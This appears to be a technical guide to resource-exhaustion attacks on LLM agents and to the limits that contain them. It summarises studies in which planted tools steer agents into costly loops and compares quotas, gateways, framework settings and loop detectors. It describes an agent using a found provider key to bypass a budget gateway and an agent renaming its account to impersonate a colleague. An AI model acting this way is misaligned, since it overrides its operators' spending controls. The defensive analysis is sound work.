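*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks by a customer of a business-software company. The customer pays a flat subscription and the company pays for the model, so extra model calls cost the customer nothing. The company also lets customers add tools that have passed a review.

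In the attack, the customer adds a tool that reports whether a background job, such as an update of the staff directory, has finished. The customer then asks the agent to confirm that the job has finished before stopping. As long as other people keep changing the directory, the update remains incomplete and the agent keeps checking. The tool's reports are accurate, and neither the tool nor the request causes the loop by itself.

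In one task, the agent normally needed five calls to create a channel and post a message. Under attack, it made 200 calls in each of three runs and stopped only at the experiment's 200-iteration limit. In the worst-affected task, API requests rose to 93.88 times the baseline. The agents still passed the checks for the original task in every attacked run.

There is little false or suspicious text here for a filter to detect. An exact-match check could catch the loop if the agent repeats the status call with the same arguments, but it would also stop an agent that has a good reason to wait for a job.

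Yu and colleagues used models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8, so newer models are also vulnerable. However, none of the experiments covers the most capable models on sale in late 2026. Yu and colleagues tested selected tasks from nine benchmarks. They kept a combination of tool and request only if it raised the number of calls past a threshold, and then ran it again. Because of this selection, their results show how far the attack can go, but not how often a random attempt would succeed. They also simulated the status reports and controlled whether the job stayed incomplete. A real directory might stop changing after a few minutes and let the agent finish.

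### Why the multipliers cannot be ranked

The highest multipliers in these experiments differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but the researchers measured different quantities against different baselines. *OTora*, included in the table, reports attacks that made shopping, email and operating-system agents produce more reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

| Study | Quantity counted | Baseline | Highest multiplier |
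|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | input tokens in a session | input tokens in its first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | output tokens per query | the same queries with an honest server | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | input and output tokens, averaged over seven problems | the same problems without the malicious tools | 142 |
| Yu and colleagues | API requests in a task | a baseline run of the same task | 93.88 |
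| Dong and colleagues | input tokens per request | a typical ordinary request | 16.4 |
| *OTora* | reasoning tokens | normal operation | 10 |

Even within one study, the highest multiplier does not always come with the highest token use or cost. Zhou and colleagues measured a 658-fold increase that started from 87 tokens. Their smallest increase, 66-fold, occurred with a model that normally wrote 1,298 tokens, and it ended at 85,037, about 1.5 times the total in the 658-fold case. In the coding agent that Lee and colleagues attacked, the model MiniMax-M2 had the highest multiplier, 142, and used 6.5 million tokens per problem, while GLM-4.6 had a multiplier of 101 and used 33.8 million. Dong and colleagues report a cost of $0.29 for Gemini, whose input increased 16.4-fold, and $1.01 for Claude, whose input increased 5.1-fold.

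On one programming problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens. If these were all input tokens at the shop's support agent's rate of $4 per million, they would cost $492 without caching, or about $25 if they could all be read from the cache. Either amount is far more than the $3.40 cost of the most expensive session in DoW-Bench, the experiment with the highest multiplier in the table. An attacker can also run up a large bill by starting many low-cost sessions. A thousand sessions at $0.715, the median cost of the attacked DoW-Bench sessions, would cost $715.

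A multiplier may also depend on where the experimenters stopped the run. The agent that went from five calls to 200 had a multiplier of 40 because the limit was 200 calls. With a limit of 20, the multiplier could not have exceeded four, and with a limit of 2,000 it might have reached 400. The useful figures for someone setting limits are the absolute number of tokens or dollars and the limit in force at the time.

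All these multipliers count computing work and leave out what the tools do in the outside world, such as paying refunds or texting customers.

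## Where to place a limit, and what agent frameworks provide

A request from the shop's support agent passes through several programs before it costs any money, and each can enforce a limit. The programs differ in the information available for checking the request and in who can change the limit.

| Place | Information available | Information missing | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
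| Instruction in the prompt | the conversation | a reliable count of calls or cost | the developer, but anyone whose text the model reads can weaken it |
| Code of one tool function or sub-agent | calls that pass through that code | calls made elsewhere in the run | the developer, and the agent itself if it can edit the code |
| Host | the task, the budget, and all model and tool calls in the run | runs on other hosts, and calls that bypass this one | the operator |
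| Gateway in front of the providers | requests from every agent that uses it | the task and often the run a request belongs to | the gateway's administrator |
| The tool's own service | each request to that tool, and its effect | model costs and other tools | whoever runs the service, possibly the attacker |
| Model or cloud provider | all billable use on the account | the purpose of the work, and effects such as refunds | the account holder, within the options on offer |

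### An instruction in the prompt

A developer can add "make at most five web lookups" to the support agent's prompt in a few seconds, and this instruction will probably shorten many ordinary runs. But the host doesn't enforce it, so if the model generates a call for a sixth lookup, the host will run it.

*Agentic AI and Security* explains why the model may do so. A language model generates a likely continuation of one long text, to which the developer, the user and the tools all contribute. It can't reliably tell instructions from content.

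The model also lacks the figures needed to stay within a budget. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model chooses the next call based on the state of the task, while the host tracks total spending and context growth. Without a signal from the host, the model favours whatever looks like progress. The host can therefore help the agent plan by reporting how many lookups remain, provided that the host itself refuses further lookups once the limit is reached.

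A prompt also cannot keep a threshold secret. OWASP's 2026 list, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, including the standing instructions. More broadly, it advises them to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model does no serious harm.

### The host and the gateway

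Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should decide whether the agent continues, because only the host has the state of the task, the authorized budget and the next model call together. In the shop, the host has a record that the customer asked about one parcel, the agent has already texted this customer and the run has cost 40 cents. The text-message service receives only a request to send another message.

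The host can also act before the next charge. Zhang and colleagues ran their checks before the model call in 25 live attack sessions. The checks stopped 23 sessions before another call, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two before the checks did. Speed is no reason to leave the checks out, since the full set took a median of 4.4 microseconds, excluding network time and token counting.

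A counter inside a single tool function is easier to write but covers less. One in `web_lookup` would count lookups but not texts, refunds or tokens. If the shop runs several copies of the host, each copy will keep its own count unless they share storage. An agent that can edit files or run code on the same machine might change the counter, so the count should be kept in a separate process that the agent has no permission to alter.

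A gateway is a separate service that receives requests from many agents, checks them and forwards them to the model provider. Its administrator can apply one rule to every team, and the developer of a single agent can't remove it. But a gateway handles requests one at a time, while a run consists of many. Microsoft compares its own product, TokenOps, with several others. LiteLLM sets budgets by project or user, Portkey by key, workspace or provider, and Cloudflare AI Gateway by user, team, application, model or provider. TokenOps is the only one in the comparison with a budget for each run. Microsoft has an obvious interest in highlighting this difference, but it does matter to buyers.

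Microsoft concedes that LiteLLM's team budget can cap a multi-step loop if all the calls use the team's key. But every other agent on that key shares the cap. Suppose the shop gives its support team $50 a day. At the prices used earlier, four steered chats of 80 model calls each would cost $53 without caching, and customers who wrote in afterwards would get no answer. To limit one chat without affecting the rest, the host has to attach a run identifier to each request, and the gateway has to keep a budget for that identifier.

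The comparison also includes Langfuse, which records what agents do and can show an operator that a run has become expensive. It cannot stop the next call because requests do not pass through it.

### Credentials that bypass the gateway

A gateway can limit only the requests that reach it. Model and cloud providers identify a customer by a credential, usually a secret key, and accept requests from any program that presents it. If the agent can run code and read such a key, it can contact the provider directly, and the gateway won't count those requests. Even without an attacker, a coding agent that receives a "budget exhausted" error might find a key in a configuration file and use it to get around the limit.

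Tools have the same weakness. Suppose the shop gives its support agent a fifth tool that runs small programs, on a machine that also stores the key for the payment service. A steered agent could then write a program that pays refunds without calling `issue_refund`, and a quota on `issue_refund` would not count them. The agent that tried to scan DN42 had full access to its operator's AWS account, so a gateway that counted only model tokens would not have stopped it from renting the machines.

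To keep an agent from bypassing the gateway, an operator can give the provider keys only to the gateway. The agent gets a key that works only at the gateway, and network rules block direct connections from its environment to the providers. The same applies to tools that cost money or have side effects. Willison (2026) quotes similar advice to isolate unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their outgoing connections, and keep cloud credentials and home directories away from them. An operator can test the arrangement by switching off the gateway and trying to call the model from inside the agent's environment. If the call succeeds, the agent can still bypass the gateway.

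### Tool services and providers

The shop's own refund service is a good place for a strict limit. It can refuse a second refund on the same order, whichever run asks, and it will still refuse if the host has a fault or someone has stolen the host's credentials. It has no information about the agent's token use, so it can't replace the host's budget.

The search service behind `web_lookup` belongs to another company and an attacker may control it, so the host should not depend on limits that the service sets for itself. It also isn't enough for clients to compare structured results with the tool's declared format, as the MCP specification recommends, because a result can match the format and still be very long or contain a request for another call.

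A provider's spending cap is a useful backstop because it covers every agent on the account, including those that bypass the gateway. For the same reason, it is too coarse to be the only limit.

### What the frameworks count

Many developers use a framework for the agent loop. The framework is a library that calls the model, runs the tools and has settings to limit model and tool calls. LangChain and its companion LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of connected steps, have three such settings.

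| Setting | What it counts | Default | Per tool? | When the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain tool-call limit | tool calls in a run or a thread | no limit | yes, if the developer names a tool | blocks the excess calls and lets the run continue |
| LangChain model-call limit | model calls in a run or a thread | no limit | no | ends the run with a message |
| LangGraph recursion limit | steps of the graph | a built-in maximum | no | raises an error |

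A run is one invocation of the agent, and a thread is a conversation that may contain several runs. LangChain's example for *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* allows five model calls per run and ten per thread. The parcel question took four model calls, so a customer who asked three questions like it in one chat would reach the thread limit halfway through the third.

By default, LangChain's tool-call limit returns an error message for each blocked call and lets the run continue until the model ends it, so the run can still be expensive. Suppose the shop allows five lookups per run, each refusal adds 100 tokens, and a steered agent keeps attempting lookups until its fortieth model call. The search fees fall from $0.40 to $0.05, but the run still reads 324,500 input tokens, for about $1.30 without caching, compared with $3.44 with no limit. A developer who keeps this default also needs a limit on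 model calls. Alternatively, the developer can set the tool-call limit to raise an error or to end the run, in which case LangChain also skips any other tool calls still waiting from the same model reply.

LangGraph's limit is on by default, which protects developers who have not thought about loops. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says the error is meant to prevent infinite loops and tells developers to pass a higher number if they need more steps. LangChain also advises checking for an unintended cycle, since only a complex graph should reach the limit naturally. Both pages use 1,000 as the example of a higher number. A developer who copies that number to get rid of the error message would allow 500 model calls, if model calls and tool calls alternate. Over those calls, the support agent would read about 126 million input tokens, which would cost $503 without caching and about $28 with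 it.

Other frameworks let developers cap the loop. As Hou and colleagues note, the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, CrewAI has a maximum number of iterations, and Microsoft's AutoGen supports termination conditions. Pydantic AI allows 50 model requests by default, but its token limits are off unless the developer sets them. A turn or an iteration can contain several tool calls, so capping either does not replace a per-tool quota. Defaults also change between versions, so it is safer to set every limit explicitly and keep a test that exceeds it, so that an upgrade cannot remove the protection unnoticed.

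### Covering the whole loop

A limit works only if every repetition passes through it, including retries after an error, hand-offs to another agent and loops inside sub-agents.

In the bisheng project, for example, Hou and colleagues confirmed an unbounded loop that the rest of the program reaches through a wrapped function. The wrapper's name describes it as a model limit check, but the loop calls the underlying model directly, so the wrapper runs only once, before the loop starts.

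Limits that each cover one part of a run can also multiply, allowing a total that nobody chose even though each limit works as intended. Suppose the shop's agent may make 20 model calls, and after each one it may start a sub-agent with its own limit of 20. One customer message can then lead to 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 model calls. If the software that contacts the provider makes up to three attempts at each call, the total can reach 1,260 attempts.

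To prevent this, the host can keep one count for the whole run and pass the run's identifier to every sub-agent. The host increases the count just before sending each request, so a retry counts like any other call. Sub-agents can have their own smaller limits, drawn from the shared total. The check must also cover model calls outside the main conversation, such as those that summarize old history or observe the agent's work, since Khan's catalogue includes overruns caused by both kinds.

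### How few MCP servers have limits

Zhang and colleagues examined public code repositories for MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, and for the software that carries messages to and from those servers. They wanted to find out how often this code has built-in safeguards. A first scan of 3,830 repositories found confirmed safeguards in 1.9%, but it covered only some of each repository's files, typically one. The researchers then drew 100 repositories at random to search in full. Of the 95 that were still public, 17 (17.9%) had a safeguard that the researchers could verify. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5% to 26.8%.

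Nine of the 95 limited the number of steps or repeated calls, seven had a rate limit, five limited the amount of text going into a model, and one limited cost. Some had more than one of these, but none had all four.

The audit also shows that a keyword search can be an unreliable way to find limits. The scan looked for terms that usually accompany a limit, such as "max cost" or "rate limit". It found them in 44 of the 95 repositories, but in 27 of those the code was not a safeguard. Eight of the nine apparent cost limits were something else. The search would also miss a limit with an unusual name, or one that an operator sets when installing the server. A public repository may have no users, so the 17.9% figure describes published code and is weak evidence about the servers that agents use most.

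The figure for cost is low partly because a server that returns weather reports, for example, has no record of the agent's budget or the price of its model. It could hardly enforce a spending limit on the agent. The scarcity of rate limits is harder to excuse, because a server can count the requests it receives.

Zhang and colleagues privately reported the risk to the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, the standard kit for connecting Python programs to MCP tools. The maintainers closed the report. According to the researchers, the maintainers replied that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model, and that the SDK does not feed results back to the model.

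The host is a better place for a budget than the MCP SDK, because the SDK only delivers a result and the host then decides whether to keep it, shorten it or call the model again. A budget in the SDK would also miss tools that don't use MCP and everything the model writes. The July 2026 version of the protocol strengthens the case for the host, because each request is now independent of earlier ones and only the host assembles the conversation. To count the calls in one run, a server needs an identifier in each request. The host should attach it, because a model steered by an attacker could change an identifier that the model writes into the arguments.

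The SDK could still offer a maximum result size or a call counter, switched on by default, without taking any decision away from the host. Currently, a developer who connects a server with the standard SDK and adds nothing has no limit on either side of the connection. The researchers sent the same report to LangChain and LlamaIndex, whose frameworks, unlike the SDK, assemble the conversation, and to the model providers Mistral and Groq. Those reports were still under review when the paper appeared. The answers from LangChain and LlamaIndex will matter more than the SDK maintainers' reply, because the maintainers argued that software like these frameworks should set the limits.

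### OWASP's guidance

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications on August 3. According to Invicti, a security vendor, the entry on unbounded consumption now focuses on the difference between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. Reasoning models, images and chains of MCP tools all make a single malicious input more expensive to answer, so the entry treats a limit on the number of requests as insufficient by itself. It also calls for controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent once some measurement passes a threshold.

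This corrects a weakness in the 2025 edition, at least for agents. In that edition, OWASP based rate limits and quotas on the number of requests one source may send in a given time, and added timeouts and limits on input size. A shop following this advice might allow each customer ten chat messages an hour. The parcel question would use one of those ten, whether the agent answers it with three tool calls or forty. The 2025 entry's limit on total actions comes closer to what an agent needs, but OWASP gave no numbers and did not specify which part of the system should count the actions. The web server that receives the chat messages can't count them, because the tool calls happen later, in the host.

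## Caps on steps and on calls to each tool

The host executes every tool call, so it can count the calls to each tool and refuse any beyond a fixed number. Every call counts, whatever its arguments, so requesting three different pages of a carrier's strike notices uses three calls from the `web_lookup` quota.

Counting calls also catches retries that other safeguards miss. Conventional software often attaches a key to a request so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a model writes its request anew each time, so a retry may differ from the original and may not match its key. If `send_sms` reports an error although the text went out, and the agent rewords the message and sends it again, the quota counts both texts.

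### The worst case under a set of quotas

Let the host allow Q_i calls to tool i in one run, and let one call to that tool cost at most c_i. With k tools, the total tool cost of the run cannot exceed

Q_1·c_1 + Q_2·c_2 + … + Q_k·c_k

however the model words its calls. If the shop's support agent may make 20 lookups, send 3 texts and pay 1 refund, the limit is 20 × $0.01 + 3 × $0.05 + 1 × $50 = $50.35. Order searches are free and add nothing, though they still need a quota to protect the database. The refund makes up more than 99% of the total. Halving the lookup quota would lower the worst case by only ten cents and would interrupt more customers.

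The host doesn't have to judge whether any text is malicious, and an attacker who knows the quotas still cannot exceed the total they allow. The attacker may well reach that total, so the shop should choose quotas whose worst case it can tolerate.

The bound holds only if the host counts each call before running it, including retries and calls that fail. If calls run in parallel, the host must also check and update the counter in one indivisible step, or two calls may both use the last allowed call. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a short guide for developers, recommends a lock for this purpose. However, its sample code allows 999,999 calls to any tool without its own quota. A default of zero is safer because a new tool then won't work until someone sets its quota.

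Each c_i must also be a true maximum. Text-message providers usually split a long message into parts and charge for each, so $0.05 is the maximum only if the host limits message length.

If the host limits the size of each tool result, a step cap limits the model's own token use, which quotas on tools do not cover. With a cap of 30 model calls and results of at most 1,000 tokens, the support agent reads at most 495,000 input tokens, which cost $1.98 without caching.

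### Charging for the effect of a call

A quota of three calls to `send_sms` protects customers only if each call reaches one person. If the tool accepted a list of 500 recipients, three calls would send 1,500 texts and cost $75. Similarly, in the DN42 case, the size of the machines mattered more than the number of requests.

The host can instead limit the total effect of the calls, such as the number of texts or the amount of money sent. Before running a call, it calculates the call's effect from the arguments and adds it to the total so far. If the new total would exceed the limit B, the host refuses the call. The total therefore stays within B however many calls the agent makes.

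For refunds, the shop could replace the one-call quota with a quota of $50 per run. A customer with two damaged items could then receive refunds of $20 and $25 in one chat, and the worst case would still be $50.35. The host must reject negative amounts, since a refund of −$50 would otherwise add $50 back to the quota. When a call's effect depends on what happens later, the host should deduct the highest possible amount from the quota. For example, starting a machine that costs $2 an hour, and that the host always switches off after three hours, would use $6 of the quota.

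Reversing an action should not restore the quota either. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks based on the work of a large payments company. In one task, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent paid out the full $60, and money that arrived later brought the balance back above the minimum. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the account was empty in the meantime. If the shop's host returned $50 to the quota each time the agent cancelled a refund, a steered agent could pay and cancel refunds indefinitely, and any cancellation that failed would cost the shop money.

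### Grouping tools that do the same thing

Suppose the shop adds `send_email` and a `notify_customer` tool that chooses between text and email. With a quota of three for each tool, a customer could receive nine messages. Grouping the messaging tools under a single quota of three messages prevents this. Grouping also works against the cross-tool attack of Zhang and colleagues, in which three tools refer the agent to one another. A call with two effects, such as a paid service that also messages the customer, should count against both groups' quotas.

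Frameworks do not always provide group quotas. LangChain's limiter covers either one named tool or all of them. In a feature request titled *Enhancement*, a developer on the LangChain forum complains of having to create a separate limiter for each tool. In the example, the search, database and API tools are each limited to ten calls per run, so together they can make thirty. A developer who wants the three tools to share ten calls has to write their own counter.

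Some tools instead need several quotas, because a single tool can run many different functions. Agents in BizAgentBench have nine tools that are always available, which they can use to find and run 601 business functions. A single quota on the tool that runs these functions would count a harmless query the same as a payment. The host has to look up which function each call invokes and count the call against the quota for that function's group.

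A command line is harder to classify, because one command can contain a loop that sends a thousand messages, so counting commands offers no protection. The operator has to keep the relevant credentials away from the command line or have the message and payment services enforce the quota.

### Sharing a quota with sub-agents

If a sub-agent starts with a fresh quota of 20 lookups, total lookups can exceed the cap. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the limits an agent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own. The agent's own use must also count, and *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that, at every level, an agent's own use plus its sub-agents' limits not exceed the agent's limit.

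The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. A sub-agent with no sub-agents of its own stays within its limit because the host enforces that limit. If all of an agent's sub-agents stay within their limits, the rule keeps the combined total for the agent and its sub-agents within the agent's limit. Repeating this step up to the main agent covers the whole run. Retries draw on the same quota, so they don't change the result. For example, the support agent could make 6 lookups itself and give 7 to each of two sub-agents, for a total of 20.

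Ye and Tan tested their rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a chain of three agents, one of which was limited to six web searches. The limits given to the agents never added up to more than the total, but in one trial an agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. A host can count a tool call before running it, but can count the tokens used by a model call only after the call ends. Ye and Tan therefore class limits on calls as fully enforceable and limits on cost as approximate.

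Sub-agents on one machine can share the host's count for the run. If they run on several machines, the host can hand out units in advance, but it must ensure that no unit can be used twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) credits Khan with showing that a budget should not be represented as an ordinary number, because software can copy it. If two sub-agents each receive a copy of "7 left", they can make 14 calls in total.

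### Total, consecutive and parallel calls

Zhang and colleagues use three caps together and define a strict, a moderate and a relaxed setting for each.

| Cap | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the whole session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Only the cap on total calls limits the damage over a whole session. A cap on consecutive turns stops an agent that keeps calling tools without giving an answer, but the count restarts after each answer. A malicious customer could keep resetting the count by asking the support agent for a short reply and then telling it to continue.

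The cap on calls in one turn limits how many calls the agent can make in a single reply. Without it, a host that checks its limits only between replies would run the whole batch. A related setting limits how many calls run at once. The *rate limiting* documentation for ai-tool-guard, a software library, gives an example in which the agent may run one deletion at a time and three a minute, while the default for other tools is 20 calls a minute. Three a minute still allows 180 an hour, so deletions also need a cap on their total.

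The caps can conflict. Under the moderate setting, an agent that makes one call per turn must stop after five calls, although the session limit is 15.

### What fixed caps cost legitimate work

Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 legitimate tasks, including data reconciliation, debugging and policy review, to test their moderate caps. The model GPT-OSS-120B carried out each task three times, once in 8 steps and twice in 12, and the caps interrupted all 60 runs at the sixth turn.

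The researchers then designed a version that enforces the cap on consecutive turns only when the tool results kept in the conversation grow abnormally. This version interrupted none of the 60 runs, although a separate $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers designed the second rule using those same 60 runs. They also ran 12 new workflows, and no defence interrupted any of them, but a true interruption rate of 20% could still produce that result. The new runs also used a different spending rule, so they don't isolate the cap's effect.

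It is also unclear how many attacks the growth-dependent cap would stop. The full set of defences stopped all 41 recorded attacks in the test, but a check on the size or growth of the prompt acted first every time. The researchers also built seven attack sequences to test the different limits. The fixed caps stopped four of these before any other limit acted, and all four kept growth low. Relaxing the caps when growth is low could let these four attacks through.

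A cap that depends on how much the conversation grows is unsuitable for actions with side effects. The result of `send_sms` may be a single word, so forty texts would hardly lengthen the conversation. Such a cap suits lookups better, because the size of their results causes much of the cost.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of caps based on the length of a known solution. They had a reference solution for each of their 50 tasks. These solutions averaged 112 tool calls, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191. The researchers counted how many of the model's 150 recorded runs would have succeeded under various caps.

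| Cap on tool calls | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the reference solution | 1 | 0.7% |
| 1.5 times | 10 | 6.7% |
| 2 times | 40 | 26.7% |
| none | 65 | 43.3% |

Even a cap of twice the reference length would have cut off 25 of the 65 successful runs. A developer who works through a task by hand and doubles the number of calls may therefore set the cap much too low.

Most of the extra calls were lookups. The model made 111 database queries per run, compared with 59 in the reference solutions, and 43 document searches or reads, compared with 12. It called the functions that carry out business operations 27 times, compared with 29. Tight quotas on business operations would probably have interrupted far fewer runs than a tight cap on all calls.

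An agent that knows its limit may adapt to it, which recorded runs cannot show. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other reviewing it. With up to six rounds and no token budget, the pair solved 42 problems. With at most three rounds, a token budget and regular reports of how much remained, it solved 37 and used 90% fewer tokens. The difference of five problems could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

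### Setting the quotas

An operator can first list every tool, including the functions behind general-purpose tools, and note what one call can cost and whether anyone can undo it. The operator can then group tools that have the same effect and measure each group in one unit.

Irreversible actions should have the tightest quotas, and they are usually a small share of all actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public interface, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share can be much higher elsewhere. For example, the support agent makes three tool calls to answer the parcel question, and one of them sends a text, which cannot be undone.

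The next step is to measure legitimate use. The average is a poor guide because some legitimate tasks take far longer than most. The median computer-use run in *AgentHorizon* (2026) took 121 steps, but the longest took 358. A cap at the 90th percentile, which was 186 steps, would stop one run in ten. For frequent, low-cost calls, a cap above the 99th or 99.9th percentile makes more sense.

Estimating the 99.9th percentile takes a lot of data, since only about one run in a thousand lies above it. If none of 5,000 runs exceeds a proposed cap, the true share of runs that would exceed it could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At 1,000 chats a day, that would be about four false interruptions a week.

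A long run may reflect errors instead of a long task. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and in BizAgentBench, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 216 calls but succeeded only once in 150 runs. The operator should measure successful runs separately and read the longest ones, in case an attacker caused them. The trial should also run under a high cap. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) found that agents generally used all the steps they were allowed, so use measured under a low cap may reflect the cap more than the task. To avoid real harm, the operator can replace payment and messaging tools with simulated ones during the trial.

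When capping refunds and other serious actions, the operator should start from the loss the business can accept. If legitimate use exceeds that amount, a person can approve the rest. The table shows quotas the shop might choose after examining 5,000 chats. The figures for past use are invented.

| Group | Unit | 99.9th percentile of use | Quota per run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order searches | calls | 12 | 20 | $0 |
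| Paid lookups | calls | 14 | 20 | $0.20 |
| Messages to customers | texts | 3 | 3 | $0.15 |
| Refunds | dollars | $120 | $50 | $50 |

The interruptions from separate quotas add up. If each of four quotas stops one legitimate run in a thousand, together they may stop up to four in a thousand.

After setting the quotas, the operator should review the runs that reach them. Some will already have done their work. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that check code for faults, 13 of 300 accepted solutions came from runs that ended at the spending limit. If many blocked runs are legitimate, the quota is too low or the tool needs a better way to return its results.

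The number of steps and calls in a run depends on the model and the tasks, so a change in either requires new measurements. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median run on the same programming tasks took 39 to 42 turns with a smaller Nemotron model and 70 to 74 with a larger one. In BizAgentBench, GLM-5.3-Flash had the same success rate as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 118 calls instead of 191. *Interlock* (2026) compares two collections of agent tasks whose median runs took 40 and 12 tool calls. Customer support runs are often shorter. *TRACER* (2026) reports averages of 4.6 to 9.8 calls, depending on the collection, for benchmark tasks from retail and telecoms support, some of them synthetic.

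### Agents that work for hours

A fixed step cap suits a support agent whose tasks are short and similar. It works less well for long-running agents, because a cap high enough for the longest jobs to finish is too high to protect shorter ones. One programming session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took more than 1,000 agent steps. With a cap of 1,000 model calls, a support agent steered by an attacker could use about $2,000 of input tokens without caching, or $105 with it.

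The longest runs can also change while typical ones stay the same. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An operator who watched only the median would not have noticed that a cap set in October was stopping more legitimate work by January.

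One solution is to apply the step cap to each stage of a long job instead of the whole job. The agent might get 40 steps to find the cause of a fault and, once the host has checked the result, another 40 to repair it. The number of stages also needs a limit, or the total number of steps is unbounded. If the agent could start a new stage just by declaring the last one complete, an attacker could get it to do so repeatedly.

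Quotas on effects need not grow with the length of the job. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own administrator account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but its only effects outside itself were the new account name and the misdirected message. A step cap would have shortened the wait, while a quota of zero on changes to user accounts would have prevented the renaming however long the agent ran.

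## Detecting repeated calls by exact and normalised comparison

A quota must allow long legitimate runs, so an agent in a loop can waste many calls before reaching it. If the shop's support agent repeats one lookup from the start, 19 of its 20 paid lookups are wasted. A repetition check can stop this loop after four or five calls if the host can tell when two calls are the same.

### The exact-match check

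The host serialises the call by writing the tool name and arguments as a single string, then computes a hash of that string. A hash is a short code that is always the same for identical strings and almost certainly different for strings that differ by even one character. The host adds the hash to a list of recent calls and counts how often it occurs there. When the count reaches a threshold, the host warns the model, refuses the call or ends the run.

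The window size and the threshold determine what the check misses. *loop_detection.go*, from the source code of a coding agent, examines the last ten steps and reports a loop if one signature occurs more than five times. It reports nothing before the tenth step, so a call repeated from the start runs ten times. The check never flags an agent that alternates between two calls, because each call makes up only five of the last ten steps. A window of twelve steps would catch the alternation but also flag an agent that checks a test result after every edit.

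Other agents count only consecutive repeats. That produces fewer false alarms, but a single different call resets the count.

The check adds almost no time or expense, since hashing a short string takes microseconds and needs no model call. It works well on accidental loops, in which a model often repeats exactly the same call. *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a developer's report, describes a model that kept calling one tool with the same parameters after receiving the response each time. According to the documentation for *tool-loop-guard*, a small software library, other safeguards miss such loops because the calls succeed, so they don't trigger rules that react to errors, and each call finishes too quickly to reach a time limit on single calls.

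In a test accompanying he-yufeng's *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls* (2026), a reviewer connected Qwen Code, a coding agent, to a simulated model that requested the same shell command in every reply. Without a check for repeated calls, the command ran 60 times and stopped only because the simulation ended. With the check, it ran nine times at a threshold of ten and four times at a threshold of five.

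The same test exposed two gaps in the first version of the fix. The check covered only the interactive terminal, so in unattended mode the command still ran 60 times. he-yufeng then moved the check into the core of the program, which handles every mode. The reviewer also tried replies that combined twelve identical commands with one different call. The check removed the identical commands but let the other call through, and the agent went on to make 27 model requests before the simulation ended.

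### Detectors in released agents

Several agents and agent-building kits check for repeated calls. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, compares both the action and its result, according to its *Agent Stuck Detector*. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line, compares only the tool name and arguments of consecutive calls. According to comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which copies Gemini CLI's rule, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection. The table's other two checks come from OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* and OpenRouter's *Doom-loop detection*, which describes a kit for building agents.

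| Agent or kit | What it counts | Threshold | Response | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | same action with same result | 4 times, or 3 if the action fails | can halt the run | yes |
| Gemini CLI | same call in a row | 5 | warns the model, then ends the turn | yes |
| Qwen Code | same call in a row | 5 | ends the turn | yes |
| OpenClaw | same call among the last 30 | 10 to warn, 20 to block | blocks only if the results are also the same | no |
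| OpenRouter | same inputs to one tool, turn after turn | set by the developer | can block, stop or switch to a stronger model | no |

These thresholds suit coding agents, whose repeated calls mostly waste tokens, but they are too high for actions with side effects. With OpenClaw's settings, the shop's agent could send a customer the same text about twenty times before the check blocked it. OpenClaw's suggested fix for false alarms is to shorten the window, but with a window of fewer than 20 calls, the count would presumably never reach the threshold for blocking.

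The counting rules create further gaps. OpenHands includes the model's "thought", its written explanation of an action, in the comparison, so repeated actions don't match if the model words the explanation differently each time. OpenRouter counts five identical calls in one turn as a single call, because the model has not yet received a result to learn from. This is sensible for detecting a confused model, but forty identical texts in one reply would also count as one call.

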